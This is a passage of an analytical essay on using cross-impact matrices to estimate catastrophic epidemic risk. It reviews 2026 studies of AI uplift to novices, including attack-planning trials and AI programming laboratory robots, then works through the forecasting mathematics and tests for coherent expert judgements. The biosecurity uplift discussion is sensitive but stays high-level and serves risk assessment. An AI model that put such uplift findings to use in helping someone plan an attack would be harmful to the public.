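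The result slightly lowered experts' estimates of the risk of a major outbreak. When Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 forecasters again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Some reduction makes sense because forecasters had expected AI to help more than it did, but newer models have since weakened the case for a lower estimate.

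### Trials and assessments from 2026

Researchers call the extra ability that AI gives a person *uplift*. The evidence for it depends heavily on whether the work is done on a computer or in a laboratory. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reported that every study comparing AI with internet access had found no significant increase in risk. There is now evidence of uplift for computer work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks.

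The figure of 4.16 is close to the fivefold advantage in event A, but it doesn't make A nearly certain, because the tasks included no physical work and the same review describes the laboratory evidence as mixed. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. Trials of novices could therefore miss the group that AI helps most. In Righetti's model, the increase comes mainly from graduates.

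In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some worked with public tools, some with a model from the start, and some first without the model and then with it. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. Some AI-assisted plans earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction in several fields, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks. It did not show that the model gave non-experts an advantage in planning biological attacks.

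Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either the company's Beam model or a competing model, Kimi K3. The difference in results was not statistically significant. Comparing the two models is a reasonable way for a company to judge whether a release would increase the existing risk. However, event A depends on how much a model helps novices beyond what they could do with the internet alone, which this comparison cannot show.

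None of these studies is a laboratory trial of 2026 models. Reflection reports that its laboratory trials are at an early stage. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces a test of how well AI interprets raw results from 100 routine laboratory tasks. The test may show whether models have become better advisers, but it involves no novices. Until someone repeats the Active Site trial, anyone estimating the probability of A has to rely on old laboratory data and newer test scores, which conflict.

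### AI and laboratory robots

Robots could remove the problem of tacit knowledge, because a novice who sends instructions to a machine does not need skilled hands. The novice does need to program the machine, which AI now does well. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on writing code for a liquid-handling robot, a fairly cheap machine that moves small measured volumes between containers. The code had to carry out a standard procedure for joining pieces of DNA.

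Every model beat the median human expert, and two models got perfect scores in all ten runs. The experts had doctorates or equivalent experience, and at least two years of programming experience. They had five hours for the task, worked without AI, and averaged 20%.

Liu and colleagues then ran one model's code on a real robot. It worked in all three attempts, and sequencing confirmed that the robot had assembled the DNA correctly. A human assistant told the model where everything was, sent it photographs and passed on error messages. Three attempts is a small sample, and the procedure is well documented and uses a commercial kit. But the experiment measured a physical result, unlike most research on AI and biology.

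The safeguards that companies build into their models made little difference, since only one of the eight models refused any of the robot requests. This is unsurprising because the request was for ordinary laboratory work. A safeguard on the robot's side, such as a check on who the customer is and what the order is for, would draw on more information.

AI that programs robots may attract more customers to robotic laboratories, and so more companies. But event R depends on whether those companies check their customers, a commercial and legal matter that Liu and colleagues did not study. Their result is more relevant to the combination of A and R, which has no cell in the ordinary matrix. If both were true, AI could supply the knowledge and the code, and the robot could do the physical work.

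The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the Active Site trial, makes a similar argument in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). It expects AI agents to coordinate several biological tools across a whole project, from planning to automated experiments, and warns that this may open new routes to misuse. It does not estimate how likely that is.

In the Active Site trial, people had AI but worked by hand, and Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for AI combined with tools that automate laboratory work. Researchers could measure that combination directly in a trial with four groups of novices: those with neither AI nor a robot, with AI only, with a robot only, and with both. They would then put the four success rates into the inequality for compounding. A trial as sensitive as Active Site's would need about 600 people, because detecting an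 interaction takes roughly four times as many participants as detecting a simple effect of the same size.

### General-purpose robots

Outside laboratories, AI has started to control general-purpose robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, published in November 2026, reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

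Neither result provides much evidence about catastrophic risk, because packing car parts is not dangerous and a simulated robot handles no real materials. Even a 96% success rate is low for long jobs. If each of 20 steps succeeds 96% of the time and failures are independent, the whole sequence succeeds only 44% of the time. That failure rate is a problem for a factory but offers little protection against a patient attacker, who could try again.

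The results are more relevant to how events are correlated. The simulated robot ran on the same kind of general-purpose model that advises novices on laboratory work. Progress in those models would therefore make both better advice and better robots more likely, even if neither helped cause the other. A conditional probability includes the effect of this shared cause, so an expert may be right that R is more likely if A happens, even though preventing A might not prevent R.

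### Manufacturing

None of the experiments described above tests the link from AI to desktop manufacturing. The robot at Mercedes-Benz worked in a large factory with an established supply chain, which is almost the opposite of event M, so its success rate cannot go in the cell from A to M. The link is still plausible, because AI might design a part, choose the settings for a 3D printer and correct an inexperienced user's mistakes, so that more people could make things they now have to order.

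A trial could fill that cell fairly cheaply. Researchers could ask inexperienced people to copy a harmless part with a 3D printer, give half of them AI help, and count how many parts passed inspection. The trial would take days instead of weeks and would not need a biosafety laboratory. Researchers could instead ask experts, as Roponen and Salo did in a workshop for the Finnish Defence Forces that collected judgements about how factors in 3D printing affect one another.

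Desktop DNA synthesis, in which users make DNA on a machine in their own laboratory, matters mainly because it weakens safeguards. Screening works best when customers have to order DNA from a limited number of companies, which can check the order and the buyer. A desktop machine removes the company from the process. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, sets out proposals that would move some of the checks to the equipment by requiring a federal licence for sensitive laboratory machines, with buyer verification, registered ownership and tracking of resales. Such a law would make M less likely, or at least less dangerous, but nobody knows by how much, so this link is a guess.

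AI attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and utilities, do not fit any of the five events. The likely harms are explosions, leaks and power cuts, but H covers only epidemics. Analysts who want to model these attacks need one event for the capability and another for the damage. They should probably run a separate study, because it would need different experts.

### Links that reduce the risk

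The strongest evidence on defence comes from expert judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make an influenza virus, and expected safeguards to cut it to 0.4%, a drop of roughly two thirds. The safeguards were demanding. Screening by DNA suppliers would be compulsory, and AI companies would have to keep their strongest models proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, and protect them against attempts to get round their rules. The two measures together brought the forecast risk close to the baseline in a milder scenario as well, where AI helped 10% of non-experts.

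These figures describe the effect of safeguards in a world where AI has already given many people a dangerous skill, but the cell from S to H should contain the average effect over worlds with and without that skill. The effect could be much smaller without the skill. If the same safeguards also removed two thirds of a 0.3% baseline risk, they would lower it by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.85 points in the world with the skill. Half of the package also concerns AI models, which event S excludes. And if M happens, screening by suppliers will catch less than the experts assumed.

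AI could strengthen the checks or weaken them. The Belfer Center proposes a central screening system that uses AI to spot suspicious orders split into pieces, and an AI-based system for detecting outbreaks early. But CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that screening against fixed lists of known dangerous sequences may miss new ones that AI designs. CSIS says current systems are far from being able to design whole new organisms, but it expects the lists to fall behind.

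Both claims are plausible, but neither has a measured effect. They also concern how well checks would work, while event S is only that the law requires them. An expert asked how A affects S might think about better screening software, criminals who evade it or governments that legislate out of fear. These considerations could lead to different estimates, and a single number in the cell would hide the disagreement. A study that takes defence seriously should split S into the legal requirement and a measurable level of performance, such as the share of test orders that screening catches.

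### Which cells have evidence

Of the 20 cells, one has a measurement for part of it, two have numbers from experts, four have only arguments, and 13 are empty, meaning that none of the evidence above bears on them. A wider search, especially on robotics and manufacturing, might fill some of the empty cells. A study that uses multipliers has to fill ten pairs rather than 20 cells, and only three of those pairs are completely empty: AI guidance with desktop machines (A and M), robotic laboratories with desktop machines (R and M), and robotic laboratories with legal checks (R and S).

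| If this happens | Effect on A | Effect on R | Effect on M | Effect on S | Effect on H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: AI guides novices | – | Partly measured: AI can program a laboratory robot, but its effect on unvetted services is a guess | Empty | Guessed: AI could help or hinder checks | Elicited: 0.7% with A, 0.3% without |
| **R**: unvetted robotic laboratories | Empty | – | Empty | Empty | Guessed: automation may open new routes to misuse |
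| **M**: desktop machines | Empty | Empty | – | Empty | Guessed: users could bypass suppliers' checks |
| **S**: strict legal checks | Empty | Empty | Guessed: licences could restrict machines | – | Elicited, but only for worlds where AI has already helped many non-experts |
| **H**: major epidemic | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | – |

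## Running a matrix of probabilities

Once experts have filled the empty cells, a program can run the matrix thousands of times, following the same process as Gordon and Helmer's card game. Before the runs, analysts have to decide what the starting probabilities mean, because the same numbers can give quite different results depending on how they are interpreted.

### Two kinds of starting probability

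Gordon describes two ways of asking experts for these probabilities. In the older one, the expert judges each event assuming that none of the others has happened. To judge H, the epidemic, the expert imagines a 2030 with no AI that can guide novices, no unvetted robotic laboratories, no desktop machines and no strict legal checks. In the second, which Gordon calls more elegant, the expert allows for the chance that the other events happen, so the answer is a marginal probability.

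In the earlier example, where A has a 30% chance, H has an isolated probability of 0.3% and a marginal probability of 0.42%.

If the experts gave isolated probabilities, the program's output is a new set of estimates that includes the events' effects on one another, and analysts should use it in place of the original answers. If the experts gave marginal probabilities, they have already allowed for those effects, so the output should be close to their answers and is mainly useful for checking them. Gordon attributes any gap to inconsistent judgements and to combinations of three or more events, which the matrix leaves out.

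### Gordon's four-event matrix

Gordon illustrates the calculation with four unnamed events. Each row after the first gives the new probabilities if one event happens.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 25% | 40% | 75% | 50% |
| If event 1 happens | – | 50% | 85% | 40% |
| If event 2 happens | 60% | – | 60% | 55% |
| If event 3 happens | 15% | 50% | – | 60% |
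| If event 4 happens | 25% | 70% | 55% | – |

The program needs odds ratios, because it will apply several effects to the same event and a probability must stay below 100%. Event 1 starts with odds of 25/75, or 0.33. If event 2 happens, the odds become 60/40, or 1.5, so the odds ratio is 1.5/0.33 = 4.5.

It also needs a ratio for each event that fails to happen. Experts don't have to supply these if their starting probabilities are marginal. Take the effect of event 3 on event 1. In 100 futures, event 3 happens in 75, and event 1 happens in 15% of those, which is 11.25 futures. But event 1 happens in 25 futures altogether, so the other 13.75 must be among the 25 futures without event 3. The chance of event 1 without event 3 is therefore 13.75/25 = 55%. In general,

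P(1 | not 3) = [P(1) − P(3) × P(1 | 3)] / [1 − P(3)].

A probability of 55% means odds of 1.22, and 1.22/0.33 gives a ratio of 3.67. In each cell of the next table, the first number multiplies the odds of the column event if the row event happens, and the second multiplies them if it doesn't.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | – | 1.50 / 0.87 | 1.89 / 0.84 | 0.67 / 1.14 |
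| Event 2 | 4.50 / 0.05 | – | 0.50 / 1.89 | 1.22 / 0.88 |
| Event 3 | 0.53 / 3.67 | 1.50 / 0.17 | – | 1.50 / 0.25 |
| Event 4 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 3.50 / 0.17 | 0.41 / 6.33 | – |

(Anyone checking a program against Gordon's paper should know that his table of odds gives 1.22 for event 4 when event 3 happens. That looks like a misprint, since a 60% chance means odds of 1.5, and his table of ratios uses 1.5.)

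### One play by hand

A single play of the matrix goes as follows.

1. Set every event to its starting odds.
2. Pick an undecided event at random.
3. Convert its current odds to a probability, odds/(1 + odds), and draw a random number between 0 and 1. The event happens if the number is below the probability.
4. Multiply the current odds of every undecided event by the matching ratio, using the first number in the cell if the event happened and the second if it failed.
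5. Go back to step 2 until no event is undecided, then record the scenario.

Suppose the program picks event 2 first and draws 0.31. That is below event 2's probability of 0.40, so event 2 happens. The odds of event 1 then rise from 0.33 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. The probability of event 3 falls from 75% to 60%, and that of event 4 rises from 50% to 55%.

The program picks event 3 next and draws 0.82, which is above 0.60, so event 3 fails. The odds of event 1 go up again, this time by a factor of 3.67, from 1.5 to 5.5, and its probability rises to 85%. Event 4 drops to 23%. If event 4 then fails too, event 1 stays at 85%, because event 4 has no effect on it. A draw of 0.12 makes event 1 happen, and the play ends with events 1 and 2 but not 3 and 4.

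In Gordon's written instructions, each step multiplies the *initial* odds. Following them literally would put event 1 at 55% after event 3 fails, discarding the effect of event 2. The program has to multiply the current odds instead, so that effects build up over a play.

### Thousands of plays

The final probability of an event is the share of plays in which it happens. With 10,000 plays, chance typically moves a result near 25% by about 0.4 percentage points. For a matrix this small, a program can instead calculate the exact average over every order and outcome, which gives the figures below.

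| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 25% | 40% | 75% | 50% |
| Final, if the starting figures are marginal | 24% | 39% | 75% | 50% |
| Final, if the starting figures are isolated | 29% | 52% | 68% | 53% |

The last row needs a different set of ratios. An expert who judged event 1 in isolation has already assumed that the other events fail, so their failure should not change the estimate. The second number in each pair of ratios therefore becomes 1. (Gordon and Hayward's 1968 program also ignored failures.) The probability of event 2 then rises from 40% to 52%, whereas it hardly changes if the experts gave marginal probabilities. An analyst can't tell which row is correct without knowing which question the experts answered.

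The close match in the marginal row is weak evidence that the judgements are consistent with one another. The ratios for failure are calculated from the starting probabilities, so they tend to pull the results back to those probabilities. For instance, if the program simulates event 2 before event 1, event 1 happens in 60% of the plays with event 2 and 1.7% of those without it, which averages exactly 25% across all plays.

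Both events happen in 25% × 50% = 12.5% of plays when event 1 comes first, but in 40% × 60% = 24% when event 2 comes first. These percentages should be equal, so the experts' answers contradict each other. Random ordering hides the contradiction by averaging the two figures.

### Sensitivity tests, policy tests and the order of events

In a sensitivity test, analysts change one doubtful judgement and run the matrix again. If the results barely change, the experts needn't spend more time on that judgement. In a policy test, analysts enter a policy as a changed starting probability or a new event, then rerun the matrix. They compare each new run with the original, which Gordon calls the calibration run, though the name doesn't refer to whether the forecasts are calibrated. They can trace a surprising result back through the matrix to find the chain of effects behind it.

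Gordon tries this on his five events in the chemical industry. One of them, a declining return on conventional research, starts with a probability of 20%. When he assumes that computers will certainly do much of the industry's research, the probability of a declining return falls to 13%. When he assumes that government intervention is certain instead, it rises to 29%.

Those changes are only about half as large as they should be. In the experts' own cells, the probability of the declining return is 5% if computers do the research and 40% if the government intervenes. The likely reason is that the program decides events in random order, so in half of the plays it decides the declining return before the event under test, which can then no longer affect it. Averaging 20% with 5% gives 12.5%, and averaging 20% with 40% gives 30%. The same averaging reproduces all eight results of Gordon's two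 tests to within about one percentage point.

The remedy is to decide the event under test first in every play. The test will then return roughly the value the expert entered in the matrix, at least when the starting probabilities are marginal, because an expert who says 5% has already counted the indirect effects. Testing one event at a time therefore adds little to reading the matrix. Testing two changes together gives a new result, but that result depends on how the program combines them.

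Random order distorts the results more when the starting probabilities are isolated. If A has a 30% chance, the risk of H should be 0.42%. But H comes before A in half of the plays, where its risk stays at 0.3%, so the program gives 0.36% and misses half of the risk that A adds.

Analysts can avoid this by fixing the order so that causes come before effects, with H last. Gordon and Hayward's program already decided an event early if others could not happen without it. But with H last, it can no longer influence other events, so the model leaves out responses such as a law that governments pass after an epidemic. The order also doesn't show when events would happen, because the experts' answers don't include dates.

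### How the program combines effects

The program calculated the 85% in the worked play from experts' answers about events 2 and 3 separately. Experts put event 1 at 60% if event 2 happens, and their answers imply 55% if event 3 fails, but nobody asked them about both together. The program multiplied the two odds ratios, which assumes that event 2 multiplies the odds of event 1 by the same factor whether or not event 3 happens.

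Other programs use a different rule. *Markov Formulation of Cross-Impact Analysis for Impact Assessment and Forecasting* (Swain, Halverson and colleagues, 1991), whose example involves three AI capabilities from a 1985 forecast, describes the usual practice as averaging the pairwise probabilities. That would put event 1 at (60% + 55%)/2 = 57.5%. The two rules give 85% and 57.5% from the same answers, and the matrix contains no information for choosing between them.

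The choice of rule determines in advance what the model will show about compounding. Suppose two independent technologies each have a 50% chance of being present, and a catastrophe has a marginal probability of 3%. For each technology considered separately, the catastrophe has a 4% chance if that technology is present and a 2% chance if it is absent. These numbers fit both examples that opened the discussion of compounding, the one where the effects only add and the one where neither technology does any harm alone. In the table, the program first determines whether each technology is present, then whether the catastrophe occurs.

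| | Neither | Either alone | Both | Extra risk from the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, if the effects only add | 1% | 3% | 5% | 0 points |
| Truth, if only the combination is dangerous | 2% | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| Program that multiplies odds ratios | 1.3% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 1.3 points |
| Program that averages | 2% | 3% | 4% | 0 points |

A program that multiplies odds ratios will report some compounding for any sufficiently rare risk that two technologies both raise, while one that averages will never report any. Both results follow from the assumed rule for combining effects, so more runs would make them more precise but would not test the assumption. A simulation can still show how a change in A spreads through R to H, because the experts judged those links. But if it shows that A and R together are worse than the sum of their effects, the analyst should try another rule before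 reporting that result.

### Rare and severe scenarios

The estimates for the rare scenarios that worry Roponen and Salo also change from run to run. A scenario expected ten times in a million plays could easily occur seven times or thirteen. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the estimate takes about ten million plays.

Sampling error is now fairly easy to remove. At any point in a play, each event has happened, failed or not been decided, so four events have 3⁴ = 81 possible positions and ten have 59,049. A program can work forward from the start and calculate the exact probability of every position without random numbers. The estimate for a rare scenario still depends on the combination rule, and more so than the estimate for a common one, because a scenario in which several unlikely things go wrong needs several multiplications in a row.

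In safety decisions, underestimating a risk usually does more harm than overestimating it. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, therefore calculate a range instead of a single estimate. They treat each expert statement as a constraint on the probabilities of all the scenarios, then search for the lowest and highest risk that the constraints allow. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, had already proposed bounds on the probability of several events happening together as a possible replacement for random plays.

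The two-technology example can be worked out by hand. Let x be the risk with both technologies. The risk with a given technology must average 4% across the cases with and without the other, so the risk with one alone is 8% − x. The overall risk is 3%, so the risk with neither is x − 4%. Since probabilities can't be negative, x lies between 4% and 8%. The multiplying program's 5.3% is one point in that range, and a cautious regulator should plan for 8%. But at 8%, either technology alone would remove the risk completely, which is hard to believe, and an expert who rules that out gives the analyst a useful new constraint. Calculating the range seems a better way to handle a catastrophe than simulation, though the range can be too wide to guide a decision.

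### Turoff's and Kane's mathematics

Murray Turoff's version, from 1972, works with the logarithm of the odds, so that effects add instead of multiplying. Turoff and Bañuls, in *Major Extensions to Cross-Impact Analysis*, describe the result as a set of influence factors that analysts can add and subtract. In Turoff's equation,

ln[Pᵢ/(1 − Pᵢ)] = Gᵢ + Σ CᵢₖPₖ,

Cᵢₖ is the influence of event k on event i, and Gᵢ is the influence of everything not on the list of events. The model multiplies each other event's influence by its probability, so an event with a 50% chance has half its full influence while its outcome is unknown.

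Turoff also avoids random numbers. The program finds the event whose probability is nearest to 0 or 1, sets it to that value, recalculates the other probabilities and repeats. The same inputs therefore always produce the same single scenario. In an 18-event model of software projects, Turoff and Bañuls give development cost overruns an initial probability of 60%, and under the conditions they test, the overruns become certain. The procedure is badly suited to catastrophes because it would probably set an epidemic with a 1% chance to 0 early on, leaving it out of the scenario.

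Gᵢ is whatever number makes the equation reproduce the expert's starting probability, so it does not make up for events missing from the list, though it can appear to. It accounts for only 9% of total influence in the software model, but such a small share does not prove that the list is complete.

Kane's KSIM tracks quantities rather than events. Each quantity, such as the share of laboratory work that robots do, is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At every time step, KSIM raises each quantity to a power, which is below 1 if the net influence on it is favourable and above 1 if it is unfavourable. A quantity at 0.25 would rise to 0.5 with a power of one half and fall to 0.06 with a power of 2. The new values determine the powers for the next step, so growth slows near the limits and feedback between quantities is easy to see. Panula-Ontto notes that the strengths of the interactions stay fixed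 for the whole period and that users must decide what the values mean. KSIM could show robotic laboratories spreading as AI improves, but it cannot give the probability of an event such as an epidemic.

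## Checking and repairing incoherent judgements

All of these programs will calculate results even from contradictory judgements, so analysts should check for contradictions first. Together, two tests find every contradiction that involves only two events. Both work only if the experts gave marginal rather than isolated probabilities.

### The range test and the symmetry test

The range test compares one cell of the matrix with the marginal probabilities of its two events. Gordon derives it from the law of total probability, which splits the chance of event a into the part that comes with event b and the part that comes without it:

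P(a) = P(b) × P(a | b) + [1 − P(b)] × P(a | not b).

The experts have given P(a) and P(b). They may not have given P(a | not b), but it must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in 0 gives the highest possible value of P(a | b), and putting in 1 gives the lowest:

[P(a) + P(b) − 1] / P(b) ≤ P(a | b) ≤ P(a) / P(b).

A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. In Gordon's example, event a has a 50% chance and event b has a 60% chance. Both events must happen in at least 10 of 100 futures and can happen in at most 50, so the chance of a if b happens must be between 17% and 83%.

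For a catastrophe, the test is useful in only one direction. Suppose AI that can guide novices (event A) has a 30% chance and the epidemic (event H) has a 0.42% chance. Then the chance of H given A cannot exceed 1.4%, so if an expert says 2%, at least one of these estimates is wrong. But the chance of A given H could be anything from 0 to 100%.

The symmetry test uses both cells of a pair. The chance that a and b both happen is a single number, so it must be the same whichever event the analyst starts from:

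P(a | b) × P(b) = P(b | a) × P(a).

It follows that the two cells must agree on direction. If b makes a more likely, then a makes b more likely.

Gordon's four-event matrix gives very different results on the two tests. The calculation below uses his numbers but is not his own.

| Pair | Both happen, starting from the first event | Both happen, starting from the second event | First event's effect on the second | Second event's effect on the first |
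|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 12.5% | 24% | Raises | Raises |
| 1 and 3 | 21.3% | 11.3% | Raises | Lowers |
| 1 and 4 | 10% | 12.5% | Lowers | None |
| 2 and 3 | 24% | 37.5% | Lowers | Raises |
| 2 and 4 | 22% | 35% | Raises | Raises |
| 3 and 4 | 45% | 27.5% | Raises | Lowers |

All twelve cells pass the range test, though the 60% for event 1 given event 2 is close to its limit of 62.5%. An analyst who used only this test would have accepted the whole matrix, but all six pairs fail the symmetry test. In three of those pairs, one cell shows an increase in probability and the other a decrease.

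A matrix can pass both tests for every pair of events and still be incoherent. Suppose three events each have a 50% chance, and experts say that no two of them can happen together. Every conditional probability is then 0, which is within range and symmetric. But the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than 100%, and these add up to 150%. To find this kind of contradiction, a program has to search for a single probability distribution over all the scenarios that fits every judgement. For the five-event study, that means 32 unknown probabilities and 16 equations, which is trivial for a modern computer.

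### Causal effects and conditional probabilities

Gordon's matrix has a reasonable defence. He asks experts, "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" Many people will take this as a question about the effect of m on n, which need not be the same as the effect of n on m.

The five-event study has an example. If many robotic laboratories take orders from unvetted customers (R), governments may respond with a law that requires strict checks (S), so R raises the chance of S. The law would then make some laboratories start checking, so S lowers the chance of R. Both causal claims can be true, but they can't both hold as conditional probabilities, because if S is more common in futures with R, then R is more common in futures with S. The three pairs with opposite directions in Gordon's matrix may describe feedback of this kind.

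The two readings can differ even without feedback. Suppose H has a 0.7% chance with A and a 0.3% chance without it, and A has a 30% chance. A is then true in half of the futures with an epidemic. The epidemic is evidence for A but does not help anyone build a better AI model, so an expert who thinks only about effects would leave A at 30%. The symmetry test would then give a joint probability of 0.21% when calculated from A and 0.13% when calculated from H, even though the expert's beliefs are consistent.

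Some asymmetries come from the way people reason. In an experiment published in 1980, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether it is more likely that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two chances are equal if blue eyes are equally common in both generations, but most of the people who saw a difference chose the first. People seem to find it easier to reason from cause to effect than from effect to cause. An analyst who finds an asymmetric pair therefore cannot tell from the numbers whether the expert has described real feedback, answered a different question or made a mistake.

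Mitchell and Tydeman reported in the 1970s that participants in cross-impact studies were often unsure what the conditional questions meant, and often assumed that one event had happened before the other. Their solution was to ask directly about the order of events and calculate ordinary conditional probabilities from the answers. Helmer (1977), in *Problems in futures research*, instead proposed an explicitly causal model, to avoid the criticisms of correlation-based versions. Roponen and Salo prefer the conditional reading because it covers connections that are not causal. For example, a heat alarm and a smoke alarm tend to go off together, though neither sets off the other.

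Under the causal reading, analysts lose the range test as well as the symmetry test, because the law of total probability applies to conditional probabilities, not to effects. They also lose the formula that Gordon's program uses to calculate what happens when an event doesn't occur, so they would have to ask experts for those effects separately. With no arithmetic left to check the answers against, they can't tell a clerical error from a considered judgement. Nor can they use the results as probabilities to calculate expected harm, unless the study also specifies which events come first and what else they depend on.

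For a study of catastrophic risk, the conditional reading seems the better default. Analysts can make this reading clear by asking, "Suppose you learn at the end of 2030 that A happened. What chance would you give H?" Experts should judge separately whether preventing A would lower the risk.

Researchers raised doubts about coherence soon after the method was introduced. Norman Dalkey's early paper on cross-impact analysis, which Linstone and Turoff (1975) included in *The Delphi Method*, has one section on consistent systems of probabilities and another on resolving inconsistencies. Jackson and Lawton set out the requirements that a set of probabilities must meet and concluded that the method had too many probability problems for quantitative use "in its present form". They still recommended it for promoting discussion and thought some results could serve as a rough guide. Their verdict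 is fair for a matrix like Gordon's, in which every pair fails, but too harsh for a study that words its questions carefully and tests the answers.

### Testing the epidemic forecasts

The range test also applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on AI and epidemics, in which the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists by early 2026. If the 0.3% is a marginal probability, the chance of AI reaching that capability by then can be at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%.

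Even 20% is hard to believe, because it implies zero risk in futures without the capability. If the risk in those futures was 0.2%, the probability of the capability was only about 8%. That is coherent for the many participants who expected AI to reach this level after 2030. Anyone who thought AI was more likely than not to reach it by early 2026 would have had to change one of the other two numbers.

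These limits apply to individual experts, not to group medians. In the following invented example, each expert is coherent but the medians are not.

| | Risk of an epidemic | Risk if AI has the capability | Chance of the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Expert 2 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 10% |
| Expert 3 | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 40% |

According to the medians, futures with the capability contribute 40% × 1.5% = 0.6% to the risk, which is twice the total risk. Analysts should therefore test each expert's answers before combining them. They can then get a coherent group estimate by averaging the experts' marginal probabilities and their joint probabilities. Dividing the average joint probability by the average probability of the capability gives the conditional probability. Here the average risk is 0.8%, or 1.7% with the capability. However, the third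 expert's high numbers dominate both figures.

### Returning a contradiction to the experts

Gordon argues that when two judgements conflict, only the participants can decide which one to change. An expert may have forgotten about event b when estimating the chance of event a, or may have underestimated the connection between them. Gordon sees what people learn by working this out as one of the main benefits of the exercise.

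Asking the experts to discuss the pairs that fail is the best repair because it is the only one that adds information, but it is slow. If every pair in a ten-event matrix failed and each took five minutes to discuss, the experts would need almost four more hours. Software that tests each answer as the expert enters it would avoid much of this delay.

The alternative is to let a program change the numbers. Selwyn Enzer, another early developer of the method, had the computer move any out-of-range answer to the nearest limit. This would lower the expert's estimate of the chance of H given A from 2% to 1.4%. That is the smallest change that brings the estimate into range, but it implies that an epidemic never happens without A, which the expert surely did not mean.

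A program can instead keep the conditional probabilities and change the marginal ones. *Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities* (Mphahlele, Olugbara and colleagues, 2011) compares two ways of doing this and examines how the revisions affect the ranking of events by expected impact. If the same expert kept the 2% risk with A and put the risk without A at 0.3%, the marginal risk would rise from 0.42% to 0.81%. The program should at least report that it has nearly doubled the estimated chance of a catastrophe.

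### Godet's SMIC

SMIC, which Michel Godet helped to develop in the 1970s, spreads the changes over all the answers. Experts give the probability of each event, and its probability if each other event does or does not happen. Godet collected these answers by mailed questionnaire, which makes it difficult to discuss every conflict with the experts whose answers caused it.

The program then searches for the set of scenario probabilities that best fits the experts' answers. For each pair of events, it compares the joint probabilities in its scenarios with those the answers imply. It squares each difference, adds up the squares, and chooses the set with the smallest total.

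Events 1 and 2 in Gordon's matrix show the effect. Their joint probability is 12.5% calculated one way and 24% calculated the other. Suppose the experts' answers about failures match what the law of total probability implies, so that event 1 happens alone in 1% of futures and event 2 alone in 27.5%. The best fit leaves those two figures unchanged and puts the joint probability halfway between the conflicting values, at 18.25%.

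| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Both | Event 1 if event 2 happens | Event 2 if event 1 happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' answers | 25% | 40% | 12.5% or 24% | 60% | 50% |
| SMIC | 19% | 46% | 18% | 40% | 95% |
| Same fit, with marginals held fixed | 25% | 40% | 18% | 46% | 73% |

The SMIC row is coherent, but an expert who said 50% would be surprised to see it changed to 95%. Holding the marginal probabilities fixed gives a more moderate result, but still changes both conditional probabilities by more than ten percentage points.

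Squared gaps also work poorly for rare events. Raising the chance of an epidemic from 0.4% to 1.4% adds about as much to the total as raising the chance of a common event from 40% to 41%, even though the first change more than triples the risk. A study of catastrophes should therefore hold at least the marginal probability of the catastrophe fixed.

### Roponen and Salo's fit

Roponen and Salo hold every marginal probability fixed. They ask experts for one multiplier per pair of states instead of two conditional probabilities, so the answers cannot fail the symmetry test. But this hides the confusion between causes and evidence instead of resolving it, because an expert who would have answered differently in the two directions can give only one answer.

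Contradictions still arise, because experts answer more questions about descriptors than the mathematics requires. Roponen and Salo illustrate this with a fictional island, Soisalo, that plans its electricity supply for 2060. Nuclear power has three possible levels and renewable energy has four. Once the marginal probabilities are known, six numbers determine the joint distribution, but the matrix contains twelve multipliers. Multiplying each one by its two marginal probabilities gives twelve joint probabilities, which should add up to 1 but instead add up to 1.014.

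With a third descriptor for energy storage, the island has 36 scenarios. The program finds their probabilities by adding one descriptor at a time.

1. Start with the marginal probabilities of the first descriptor.
2. Add the next descriptor. Choose its probabilities, given each combination of the earlier ones, so that the joint probabilities come as close as possible to those that the multipliers imply. Keep its marginal probabilities exact.
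3. Calculate the probability of every combination so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the descriptors are in.

The program can also list the multipliers it changed most, so that analysts can discuss those with the experts. This is a good compromise between discussing every conflict and discussing none.

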